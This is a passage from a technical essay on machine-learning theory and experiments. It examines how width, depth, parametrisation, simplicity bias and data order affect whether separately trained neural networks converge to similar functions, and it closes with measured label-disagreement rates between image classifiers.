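(κ/N)·y²·t²·e^(−2t).

The spread in predictions across seeds on the training example rises from zero, peaks at t = 1, when the error has fallen to 37% of its initial value, and returns to zero as every run fits the example. On a new input, the spread doesn't return to zero, because the final prediction is y times a ratio of two kernel values, as in the example above, and this ratio varies from seed to seed.

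Bordelon and Pehlevan extended this analysis to networks that learn features. To test their theory, they trained 1,000 networks, each with 256 hidden units, on a single example. The measured variances closely matched the theory, and the squared deviations from the infinite-width limit scaled as 1/N, where N is the network width. Stronger feature learning lowered the final variance of the networks' predictions on a new input.

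More training examples made the variance larger. In a linear network with one hidden layer and P training examples, the variance added an amount proportional to P/N to the training error, and the formula no longer held once P was comparable to N. When every step used fresh data, the number of input variables replaced P. Real datasets have far more examples than a layer has units, so this theory alone cannot show that networks of practical width are wide enough.

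Comparing networks of different widths at the same training step can also mislead. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, eight at each width. At a given step, the wider networks varied more from seed to seed because they learned faster and were at a later stage of training. At the same training accuracy, the wider networks consistently varied less.

### Measurements at realistic widths

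In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks of practical width already behave like their infinite-width limits. They used µP and mostly trained on each example only once, which avoids memorisation. The datasets were CIFAR-5m (five million images similar to those in CIFAR-10), about a million ImageNet images, and Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text in which the network predicted hidden words).

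They compared predictions on individual test items as well as average losses. For each item, they recorded the logit each network gave the correct answer, then calculated its root-mean-square distance from the logit of the widest network, which stood in for the infinite-width limit. This distance shrank steadily as width grew, and so did the difference between networks of successive widths.

| Data | Network | Training | Width at which behaviour was nearly consistent |
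| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-5m | ResNet-18 | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavy random changes to the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | Four-layer transformer | One pass | About 4,000 |

Width here means the number of channels per layer in the image networks and the length of each token's vector in the transformer. GPT-3, from 2020, had a width of 12,288, so even the largest value in the table is realistic.

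These results depend on the parametrisation. Vyas and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under tangent-kernel scaling and µP, matching the two so that networks of width 128 behaved identically. Under tangent-kernel scaling, wider networks learned more slowly and performed worse because their features changed less. Under µP, wider networks learned slightly faster, and the networks approached their infinite-width limit at smaller widths than under tangent-kernel scaling.

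The variance due to the starting weights was inversely proportional to width. Ensembles also show this effect of width. Vyas and colleagues averaged the logits of an ensemble's members. By the formula in the previous section, the resulting fall in cross-entropy measures how much the members' probabilities differ. For wide networks, the ensemble was barely better than one of its members, so the members must have given nearly the same probabilities.

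Even an ensemble of many narrow networks had a higher loss than a single wide network, so averaging did not remove the whole difference. Vyas and colleagues call this gap the bias of narrower width, and it was much larger than the variance, especially on the harder tasks. Suppose wide networks predict 0.70 for some input, while narrow networks predict 0.60 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02. The predictions of two narrow networks then have an expected squared difference of only 0.0008, although both are about 0.1 below those of the wide networks. Separate runs can therefore agree closely at widths well below those in the table.

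The tangent kernel partly explains this bias. It divides the target function into patterns that the network learns at different speeds. In a simple fixed-feature test, Vyas and colleagues found that these speeds hardly changed with width, but that narrow networks had more of the target in the slowly learned patterns. This was true of the kernel averaged over seeds, so averaging more narrow networks cannot correct the bias.

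### Longer training and repeated data

The agreement across widths weakened as training continued. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks initially followed the loss curve of wide ones and then fell behind. The wider the network, the later it fell behind. A GPT-2-style model trained on 2.5 billion tokens of web text showed the same pattern. The width needed to approximate the infinite-width limit therefore grows with training time. Late in training, the extra loss due to limited width followed power laws whose exponents differed between tasks and were far from the 1 that leading-order theory predicts.

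Mathematical guarantees also weaken with time. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) addresses earlier guarantees whose bound on the gap between a finite network and its limit grows exponentially during training. For example, if the bound is e^t/√N, where N is the number of units, it stays below 1 only until t = ½·ln N, which is 4.6 for 10,000 units and 6.9 for a million. Adding random noise to every update can remove this dependence on time under certain conditions. Real networks may also diverge more slowly than an exponentially growing bound allows.

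Repeating the data had mixed effects. Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over 200,000 CIFAR-5m images. On those training images, neither the variance nor the bias went to zero at the largest widths they tried, but on test images both nearly did. Test-error curves also converged at realistic widths after twenty passes over CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of about 95%. But when networks trained on 50,000 images, half of which had noisy labels, the variance was much larger and some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones. Wide networks therefore agree less reliably when they train for long enough to memorise noisy labels.

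### Variation from the order of the data

Vyas and colleagues trained every member of an ensemble on the same batches in the same order. The variance they measured therefore reflects differences in the starting weights but not in the data order.

Greater width gives no reason to expect the effect of data order to disappear. All the units train on the same batches, so a batch that pushes the output upwards does so through all of them, and averaging over units does not cancel the effect. Vyas and colleagues found evidence of this on CIFAR-5m. Early in training with small batches and a high learning rate, the loss fluctuated, and the fluctuations matched closely across widths. The infinite-width limit in these experiments is therefore deterministic only for a given sequence of batches.

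The order of the data can matter about as much as the starting weights. Kim and colleagues trained their 300-million-parameter language model five times for each combination of random choices. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and the combined standard deviation would be 0.0105. The smaller measured value suggests that either source alone can produce most of the variation, although five runs give only rough estimates. These figures cover only the overall loss, not individual predictions.

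### How fluctuations build up with depth

In a plain network, where each layer's output replaces the previous one, randomness accumulates from layer to layer. Let q be the average squared output of a layer of N units. For ReLU units with the usual starting scale, the next layer multiplies q by an average of N independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 5. That average has variance 5/N. After L layers, the variance of q relative to its squared mean is

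(1 + 5/N)^L − 1,

which is close to e^(5L/N) − 1 for wide networks. The ratio of depth to width therefore matters more than the width alone. The table gives the standard deviation of q as a share of its mean.

| Width | Depth | Standard deviation of q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 | 32% |
| 100 | 8 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 70% |

In *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, Nica and Ortmann (2026) tested the effect of these fluctuations with about 17 million random networks of width 100 for each depth. At infinite width, the output of a single unit follows a bell curve. The simulated outputs departed further from that curve at layers 2, 4 and 8, and a correction based on the formula above matched them better than the curve did.

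The difference between a network's outputs for two inputs behaves similarly. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) shows that the logarithm of the squared distance between the two outputs follows a random walk over the layers, with steps that fluctuate by about 1/√N. Averages can then mislead, as the paper illustrates with a simple random product. If each layer multiplies a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean over networks stays the same at every depth. But the quantity shrinks in most networks, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, while a few networks with mostly 1.1s keep the mean up.

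These results describe untrained networks, but the same fluctuations affect training through the tangent kernel. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) proved for plain ReLU networks that the kernel's mean square, divided by its squared mean, grows like e^(5L/N) up to constant factors. If depth L and width N grow in proportion, the kernel stays random even in an infinitely large network, and networks with different seeds begin training with different kernels.

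Training can partly counteract this accumulation. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that variance built up from layer to layer in four-layer linear networks. Stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance during training, but by the end, feature learning had reduced the kernel's variance relative to its squared mean.

The build-up also depends on the architecture and the starting weights. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) reports that infinite-width predictions fail in feedforward networks once depth is comparable to width. In linear recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every step, they fail after only about √N steps at width N. For a width of 10,000, that means on the order of 10,000 layers or 100 recurrent steps. A rough explanation is that independent errors in different layers partly cancel, whereas a recurrent network repeats the same error. *Neural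 Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) found that the kernel's relative variation could fall with depth after reaching a peak when the starting weights were in the "ordered phase", where different inputs become more alike from layer to layer.

### Residual networks

Most modern deep networks, including ResNets and transformers, are residual networks, in which each block adds a change to a shared vector instead of replacing it. If the changes are small enough, randomness need not build up with depth.

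One choice is to multiply each block's output by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks. In an untrained linear network of width N, each block then changes the squared length of the shared vector by a random proportion with a variance of about 4/(NL). Over L blocks, these variances add up to about 4/N, regardless of depth. At width 100, the total proportional change therefore has a standard deviation of about 20%, whether the network has 100 blocks or 1,000.

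Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, proved that the output after a fixed number of gradient steps approaches the same deterministic value as width N and depth L grow, regardless of their relative rates. The root-mean-square error is at most a constant times 1/√N + 1/√L. The result requires clipping, which limits the size of each update. Without clipping, the expected squared output after a single step grows without limit as depth increases at a fixed width, even though nearly all runs behave normally. A few extreme runs could then dominate the expected D, so it would be a poor guide.

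In tests with five seeds, networks of different shapes converged toward the same outputs on an artificial regression task and a particle-physics dataset. On the regression task, the error fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the width, so the squared error fell roughly as 1/N, as in the formula for one hidden layer. The error also fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the depth, until the error due to width dominated. Networks with five kinds of nonlinear unit behaved similarly, although the proof covers only linear ones.

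Depth can also reduce seed dependence if each block's contribution is scaled down. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) studies networks with L blocks of M hidden units, in which each unit's contribution is divided by LM. The network then averages over all LM units, as if they belonged to one wide layer. If the vector that the blocks read and update has a fixed dimension, the output after a fixed number of training steps is within a constant times 1/L + 1/√(LM) of a deterministic limit. The 1/L term comes from dividing a smooth path into L steps, not from random weights. The 1/√(LM) term depends on the seed, and it shrinks with depth even if each block has only one hidden unit.

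Chizat tested this on ten examples, training until the loss was nearly zero. The error closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), where L is the number of blocks and M is the number of hidden units per block. Only the second term depends on the seed. With one hidden unit per block, it falls from 0.022 for 100 blocks to 0.0022 for 10,000, so the output varies less between seeds even though the individual weights stay random.

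The length of the shared vector also limits agreement. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) lets this length, E, grow together with L and M. In small tests, the output error had two parts, about 0.15·E/(LM) and about 0.9/√E. With L = 50 blocks and M = E = 2,000, these are 0.003 and 0.020. Adding blocks would therefore help little, and halving the larger part would require a vector four times as long.

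If these rates hold, making a network 1,000 times larger in the best proportions reduces the output error about fourfold and D about 16-fold. The proven rate is slightly slower and implies a roughly tenfold reduction in D. The theorem's conditions on shape fit the Llama 3 language models, whose blocks have three to four times as many hidden units as the shared vector has entries. But the constants in the proof grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so the theorem gives no useful limit on disagreement after a full training run of a language model. The tests used only ten examples and 15 steps.

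## Why training picks similar functions among the many that fit

The averaging argument requires both networks to have close to the lowest population error for their size. A low training loss does not guarantee this, because a large network can usually fit its training data with many functions that differ on new inputs.

Suppose the training data are the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line f(x) = x passes through all three. So does the curve g(x) = x + 4x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at each training input. At x = 1.5, f gives 1.5 and g gives 0. At x = 3, f gives 3 and g gives 27. Increasing the 4 makes these differences grow without limit, while the training loss stays at zero. The midpoint identity also holds on the training set, but there it implies only that f and g agree on the three training inputs.

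Real networks can compute functions as unhelpful as g. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that deliberately produced networks with zero training loss and random behaviour on test data. Ordinary training rarely produces such networks, and researchers offer two main explanations. One is that networks tend to learn the same easy examples and simple patterns first, whatever the seed. The other is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones.

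### Easy examples first

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starts. At many points during training, they calculated the share of the 27 networks that classified each image correctly. If the networks had learned independently, at 60% accuracy about 16 of the 27 would have been right on a typical image, and the chance of all 27 being right on a given image would have been about one in a million.

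After a few passes over the data, most images were labeled correctly by either nearly all of the networks or almost none. As training continued, images moved into the group that nearly all of the networks got right. When networks mislabeled an image, they also tended to give it the same wrong label.

To compare different kinds of model, Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by the share of models that classified it correctly, averaged over training, so images learned early got high scores. They then correlated the scores from different groups of models. One comparison used AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple linear classifiers one at a time.

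| Models compared | Data | Correlation of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two groups of 13 ResNet-50s | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| Small VGG networks and AdaBoost, using pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| Small VGG networks and AdaBoost, using another network's features | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

AlexNet finished with an error of 45% and ResNet-50 with 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Networks trained on different random parts of the training data also learned the test images in almost the same order, so the order does not depend on the networks seeing the same training data. The low correlations with AdaBoost suggest that the order depends on the type of model.

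The correlation of 0.99 is between averages over 13 networks, and averaging smooths out differences between single runs. The shares near 0 and 1 are more direct evidence that individual networks get the same images right.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks have a distributional simplicity bias, meaning that they use simple statistics of their inputs before more complex ones. For images, networks would first use the average value of each pixel in each class, then the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and later patterns involving three or more pixels.

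Belrose and colleagues tested whether networks rely on simple statistics by training them on real images and evaluating them on altered ones. They changed pictures of one class, such as airplanes, as little as possible until the averages and covariances of their pixel values matched those of another class, such as birds. A network that relied only on these statistics would classify the altered airplanes as birds.

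When CIFAR-10 images were altered to have the statistics of another class, one type of network gave over 40% of them that class's label after 1,024 of 65,536 training steps. Guessing would give 10%. Later in training, this figure often fell below 10% as the networks came to use more complex patterns. Network size made very little difference.

The same paper examined Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The test texts were random tokens that matched the training data's frequencies of either single tokens or adjacent pairs. Early in training, the loss reached its low point on the single-token text before it did on the pair text. Several model sizes had five or ten runs with different seeds, and the seed had very little effect on the loss curves. The runs evidently passed through similar stages, but they may still have made different predictions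 for individual tokens, because the curves show only average losses.

Belrose and colleagues motivate this order by writing the expected loss as a sum of terms. The term for patterns among k input values is divided by k!, which is 2 for pairs and 24 for groups of four. The terms with small k therefore tend to dominate the loss at the start of training. The argument is heuristic because training changes the other factors in each term.

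*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found the same progression in networks that generate images by removing noise. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, warns that training may favour patterns because they are common in the data, and that these patterns may happen to be simple. Either bias would help separate runs agree, because they learn from the same distribution.

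### Counting the parameter settings behind each function

The parameter-to-function map assigns each parameter setting to the function it computes. Because of permutation symmetry, many settings compute each function, but some functions have far more settings than others.

Even for a single unit with two binary inputs, some functions come from more parameter settings than others. Suppose the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Each weight is 1 or −1, and b is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. That gives 16 parameter settings and 16 possible functions of the two inputs. Four settings make the unit always output 1, and four make it always output 0. The other eight settings each produce a different function, and no setting produces the remaining six functions.

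Now suppose the training data require an output of 1 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Six settings fit, and four of them always output 1. If two runs each pick one of the six at random, they agree on the unseen input (0, 1) 72% of the time. If the runs instead picked at random from the four functions that fit the data, one of which the unit cannot compute, they would agree only 50% of the time.

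*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this imbalance in a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The 128 possible input combinations allow 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. The paper sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. A curve fitted to the counts suggested that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

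The most common functions were simple, in the sense that a computer could compress their lists of 128 outputs into short descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues relate this to a general bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce f, K(f) is the approximate length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants for the network. If a = 1, adding ten bits to the description lowers the bound about 1,000-fold.

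A correlation between common functions and simple ones does not prove that simplicity causes good predictions. To test whether it does, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions and trained them again. They used the same 128 inputs and trained on 64 of them, which leaves 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, functions that fit the training data. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

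The networks used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. Increasing the spread of the random weights made complex functions more common. After training, networks with the wider spread made many more errors than those with the narrower spread when the target function was simple. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Even the strongly biased networks reached many different functions from 1,000 random starts on the same training examples. The bias makes some functions much more likely than others, but it doesn't guarantee that two runs will produce the same one.

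### How much does gradient descent add?

If most parameter settings that fit the data give similar functions, almost any training method should find one of those functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. They stopped each run when the network first classified every training example correctly, then counted how often each set of test labels appeared. They compared these counts with the probability that random weights that fit the training data would give the same test labels, which they estimated using an infinite-width approximation.

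The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly for several architectures, on images, film reviews and radar data. The paper concludes that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias, although the choice of optimiser makes a measurable difference. All the tasks had only two classes.

By contrast, Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that networks trained by gradient descent did better on test data than networks whose weights were drawn at random until they fitted the training data. Greater width helped the networks trained by gradient descent but not the random ones, and greater depth harmed both. The experiments used at most 32 training examples, because random guessing almost never fits a larger set.

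*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used up to 600 training examples and networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each fixed at 1 or −1. Its method takes a random walk through the weight settings and becomes less likely to return to accuracy levels it has already visited often. This lets it reach the very rare settings that fit every training example and estimate how many of them have each test accuracy. The table gives results for the paper's basic network. "Random fit" is the most common test accuracy among the settings that fit every training example. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures.

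| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent on MNIST fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points, but with a deeper network it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains much of the conflict between earlier studies, since another group had used larger training sets and found that typical fits often did as well as gradient descent.

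More data also narrowed the range of test accuracies among the settings that fit. But models with similar accuracy can make different predictions, as the four-corner example showed.

Whether good generalisation requires gradient descent may also depend on the network's shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved for a simple setting that typical fits generalise poorly when a network is wide compared with its depth, so gradient descent is necessary. In the same setting, typical fits generalise well when the network is deep compared with its width.

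### A shared path through prediction space

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions of many networks throughout training. A manifold is a curved surface, possibly with more than two dimensions, inside a larger space. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, combining six architectures with three optimisers, several learning rates and batch sizes, and ten seeds. Some runs also used a penalty on large weights or random changes to the images. Saving each network at about 70 points in training gave 151,407 models.

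With 50,000 training images and ten classes, a model's position in prediction space consists of 450,000 independent probabilities. Mao and colleagues measured the distance between two models by averaging log(1/S), the measure of disagreement from the cross-entropy bound, over the images.

They then used a relative of principal component analysis to give each model a set of coordinates. The full set reproduces every distance exactly, and the first few capture as much of the overall pattern as possible. A difference in some coordinates reduces the distance between two models, unlike on an ordinary map.

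| Predictions compared | Captured by 3 dimensions | Captured by 50 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

Architecture had the largest effect on a network's path through prediction space, followed by the optimiser. Networks that differed only in their starting weights followed very similar paths. A large ResNet followed nearly the same path as a small one but got further in the same number of steps. Networks that had first learned random labels started elsewhere in prediction space but soon joined the path. Many of the models that strayed far from it were trained with the optimiser Adam or with large batches.

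As Mao and colleagues added runs with new starting weights, the share of variation in the weights that a few dimensions captured fell in proportion. The runs were therefore spread out in parameter space even though their predictions followed similar paths.

The low dimension partly reflects where the paths begin and end. Untrained networks give every class about the same probability, and successfully trained networks end near the correct training labels. Mao and colleagues built a second map from only four reference points: equal probabilities, the correct labels, and average predictions from early and late in training. This map preserved the distances between models about as well as the first few dimensions of the original map.

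Such a map can hide substantial disagreement between finished models. Suppose two networks make identical predictions on 95% of images, but on the other 5% each gives 99% probability to a different class and 1% to the other network's choice. The distance between them is only about 0.08, while the distance from equal probabilities to the correct labels is 1.15. The map's main dimensions mostly capture the larger distances, so they could miss this disagreement. Eaton and colleagues also point out that such visualisations do not formally explain why separate runs agree.

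Mao and colleagues suggest that the shared path comes from the structure of typical data and the common starting point. In tests on artificial data, ten dimensions still captured 85% of the pattern when networks started from ten different points in prediction space, so a common start is not essential. A follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), uses linear networks to argue that the low dimension comes from the task rather than from a lack of flexibility in the networks.

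### Tiny changes at the start

Training can be sensitive to small changes even when networks follow similar paths. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on identical batches with all other randomness removed. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large loss barrier between the finished networks.

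The sensitivity faded quickly. The same changes caused much smaller barriers when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network was more stable, as was one whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers.

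Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers either, and Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks computed different functions. A remaining barrier is weak evidence of that, for the reasons given earlier. But the two copies also had different internal features, and averaging the copies' outputs generally improved accuracy more when their features were less alike, so their predictions must have differed on some images.

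Tiny changes, such as the rounding differences in the experiments of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, can alter the predictions for a minority of images while two training runs still learn most of the others in a similar order.

Starting from a trained network usually makes further training more stable, but longer initial training does not always help. Kwok and colleagues took copies of the language model BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and two million training steps, then trained them on five new language tasks. On two of the tasks, the copy with the most initial training had the largest barriers.

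### Tasks without a shared order

Hacohen and colleagues also constructed tasks on which networks learned examples in different orders. One used striped patterns in 12 overlapping classes that differed in angle and colour. For most of training, the share of networks that classified each image correctly clustered around the average accuracy instead of near 0 and 1. By the end, the shares for test images had partly split into a group near 0 and a group near 1, so networks can learn examples in different orders and still end with somewhat similar predictions.

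On another task, networks had to separate points from two heavily overlapping clouds, and the order in which they learned the points looked independent from run to run. When the researchers gave photographs of small mammals random labels, the networks memorised every training label, but again in different orders, and their test accuracy was no better than chance. Hacohen and colleagues found no real dataset on which the shared order disappeared.

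## Measured disagreement between image classifiers

Separately trained networks learn most photographs in a similar order but end up computing different functions. On standard image collections, two networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy label about 5% to 27% of test images differently. They disagree far less often than they would if their mistakes were independent, but too often to dismiss the differences as noise.

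### Different seeds, different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained two small convolutional networks and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reaching test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and saved copies of the networks during training. For each pair of copies, they calculated the fraction of images that the two labelled differently and the cosine similarity of their weights. Cosine similarity is 1 if two weight vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

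Copies from the same run had similar weights and similar predictions. Finished networks from different seeds had almost perpendicular weights, and their predictions clearly differed. The angle between the weights is weak evidence of a real difference between the networks, since unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The differences in predictions are much stronger evidence, because reordering hidden units cannot produce them.

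Fort and colleagues also made variants of a single trained network by moving its weights in random directions, switching off random units, or drawing new weights from a Gaussian fitted to its weights near the end of training. Many variants were far from the original in parameter space but made similar predictions. Variants whose predictions differed more from the original's were also less accurate. At a given accuracy, networks trained from new random seeds differed more from the original in their predictions than the variants did, and the gap was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

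In the same study, Fort and colleagues followed a curved low-loss path between two trained networks and measured directly how the predictions changed along it. The predictions changed even though accuracy stayed fairly constant. Garipov and colleagues had inferred this change from the accuracy of ensembles.

"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" concluded that different seeds lead to "entirely different modes in function space". Part of the evidence was a map made with t-SNE, which places similar models near each other on a flat page. Each run formed its own cluster. But t-SNE mainly preserves which models are close neighbours, and the distances between clusters mean little, so separate clusters could appear even if the runs agreed on nine images in ten. A map by Mao and colleagues, which preserves large distances better, showed networks with different starting weights following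 very similar paths during training. The two maps are compatible if runs share most of their predictions and differ consistently on the rest.

A useful reference point is the disagreement between two networks whose errors are unrelated. If both have error rate e on a task with C classes, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong classes, they disagree on a share

2e(1 − e) + e²(C − 2)/(C − 1)

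of inputs. The first term covers images that exactly one network gets right. The second covers images that both get wrong in different ways. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, the total is 18.9%. None of the independently trained networks in the study reached this limit.

### How often finished networks disagree

Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured label disagreement on five datasets, with ten runs for each. Besides CIFAR and ImageNet, they used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). The first two columns of results in the table are their measurements. The third comes from applying the formula above to their error rates, and the last is derived from how often a second network gave a different label to an image that the first got wrong.

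| Data and network | Test error | Measured disagreement | Disagreement if errors were unrelated | Both networks give the same wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, LeNet5 | 12.8% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 15.2% | 42.2% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 46.3% | 8.4% |
| iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 27.0% | 62.8% | 17.8% |

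Measured disagreement is between 36% and 60% of what unrelated errors would produce, because separately trained networks make many of the same mistakes (last column). Two ImageNet networks give the same wrong label to about 13% of the validation images. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, this would happen on about one image in 17,000. Some of the shared mistakes must come from the images themselves, since a husky is much easier to mistake for a wolf than for a teapot.

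Of the ImageNet images that one network classifies correctly, a second network misclassifies 5.9%. On CIFAR-100, the figure is 11.4%.

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine loss functions. For each loss, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was below 0.2 percentage points. Yet even the most similar pair among all 72 networks gave different labels to 13.9% of the validation images. Networks trained with the same loss generally agreed more than networks trained with different losses, so the predictions alone were usually enough to identify the loss.

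Combining networks removed much of this variation. When the eight networks trained with each loss voted on the label, the votes for the two losses with the least similar predictions differed on 11.5% of images, which was less than the disagreement between any two single networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. Two averaged pairs disagreed on 4.0% of images, compared with 5.7% for two single networks. This 30% drop is close to the 29% reduction in the typical difference between predictions that results from averaging two independent runs, which halves the variance.

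### Why disagreement often equals test error

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the disagreement rate in the table is almost the same as the error rate. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal noticed this pattern in pairs of neural networks, kernel methods and decision trees trained on separate samples. Two models with error rate e can disagree on any fraction of inputs from 0 to 2e, so there is no obvious reason for the disagreement rate to be near e.

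*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the pattern nearly holds even when both networks train on the same images. The table shows the results for ResNet-18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with each row averaged over 100 networks.

| What differs between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
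| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore remains when two runs share every training image. Sampling new training images as well as new starting weights, as in the basic setting of Eaton and colleagues, increases disagreement by only about four percentage points.

Disagreement between runs matches their error on average, but not on each image. Nakkiran and Bansal found that on many images the runs disagree more often than they are wrong, and on many others less often. These differences cancel out in the average. The match therefore can't be explained by assuming that each image is either easy enough for every run to get right or so hard that every run guesses at random, because disagreement would then equal error on every image.

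Jiang and colleagues explained the cancellation by calibration. The runs' combined predictions are calibrated if, among the images that a share q of runs assign to a class, a share q belong to that class. For example, if 90% of runs label each image in some group "cat" and 10% label it "dog", calibration means that 90% of the images in the group show cats and 10% show dogs.

Two random runs disagree on one of these images if the first says "cat" and the second "dog", or the reverse:

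0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

For the error rate, 10% of runs are wrong about each cat and 90% are wrong about each dog. Weighting by the numbers of cats and dogs gives

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The disagreement rate and the error rate are both 2q(1 − q) for any vote share q, because the true label acts like the vote of one more run. The two rates therefore match in every such group and overall. They do not match on single images. The runs disagree 18% of the time on every image in the group, but they are wrong 10% of the time about a cat and 90% of the time about a dog. A similar argument works for any number of classes.

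Now suppose that only 80% of the images in the group show cats, although 90% of the runs still predict "cat". Disagreement stays at 18%, but the error rate rises to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. Because the predictions are more one-sided than the true labels, the runs match each other more often than they match the labels.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed a measure of how poorly calibrated the models' votes are. In their experiments, the gap was 1.2 percentage points and the limit was 4.4 when both the images and the starting weights differed. When only the starting weights differed, the gap was 3.0 and the limit was 9.8. The limit was well above the gap in both cases, but it was larger where the gap was larger.

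The theorem does not explain why the votes are calibrated, and checking their calibration requires labelled data. This calibration is a property of the whole collection of runs, whereas a single network's predicted probabilities are usually overconfident.

The averaging argument limits how much numerical predictions can differ, not how often labels differ, so a high label disagreement rate does not contradict it. But Bhojanapalli and colleagues report that ImageNet networks could also give very different probabilities to the correct class, even when all of them predicted it.

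### Where the equality fails

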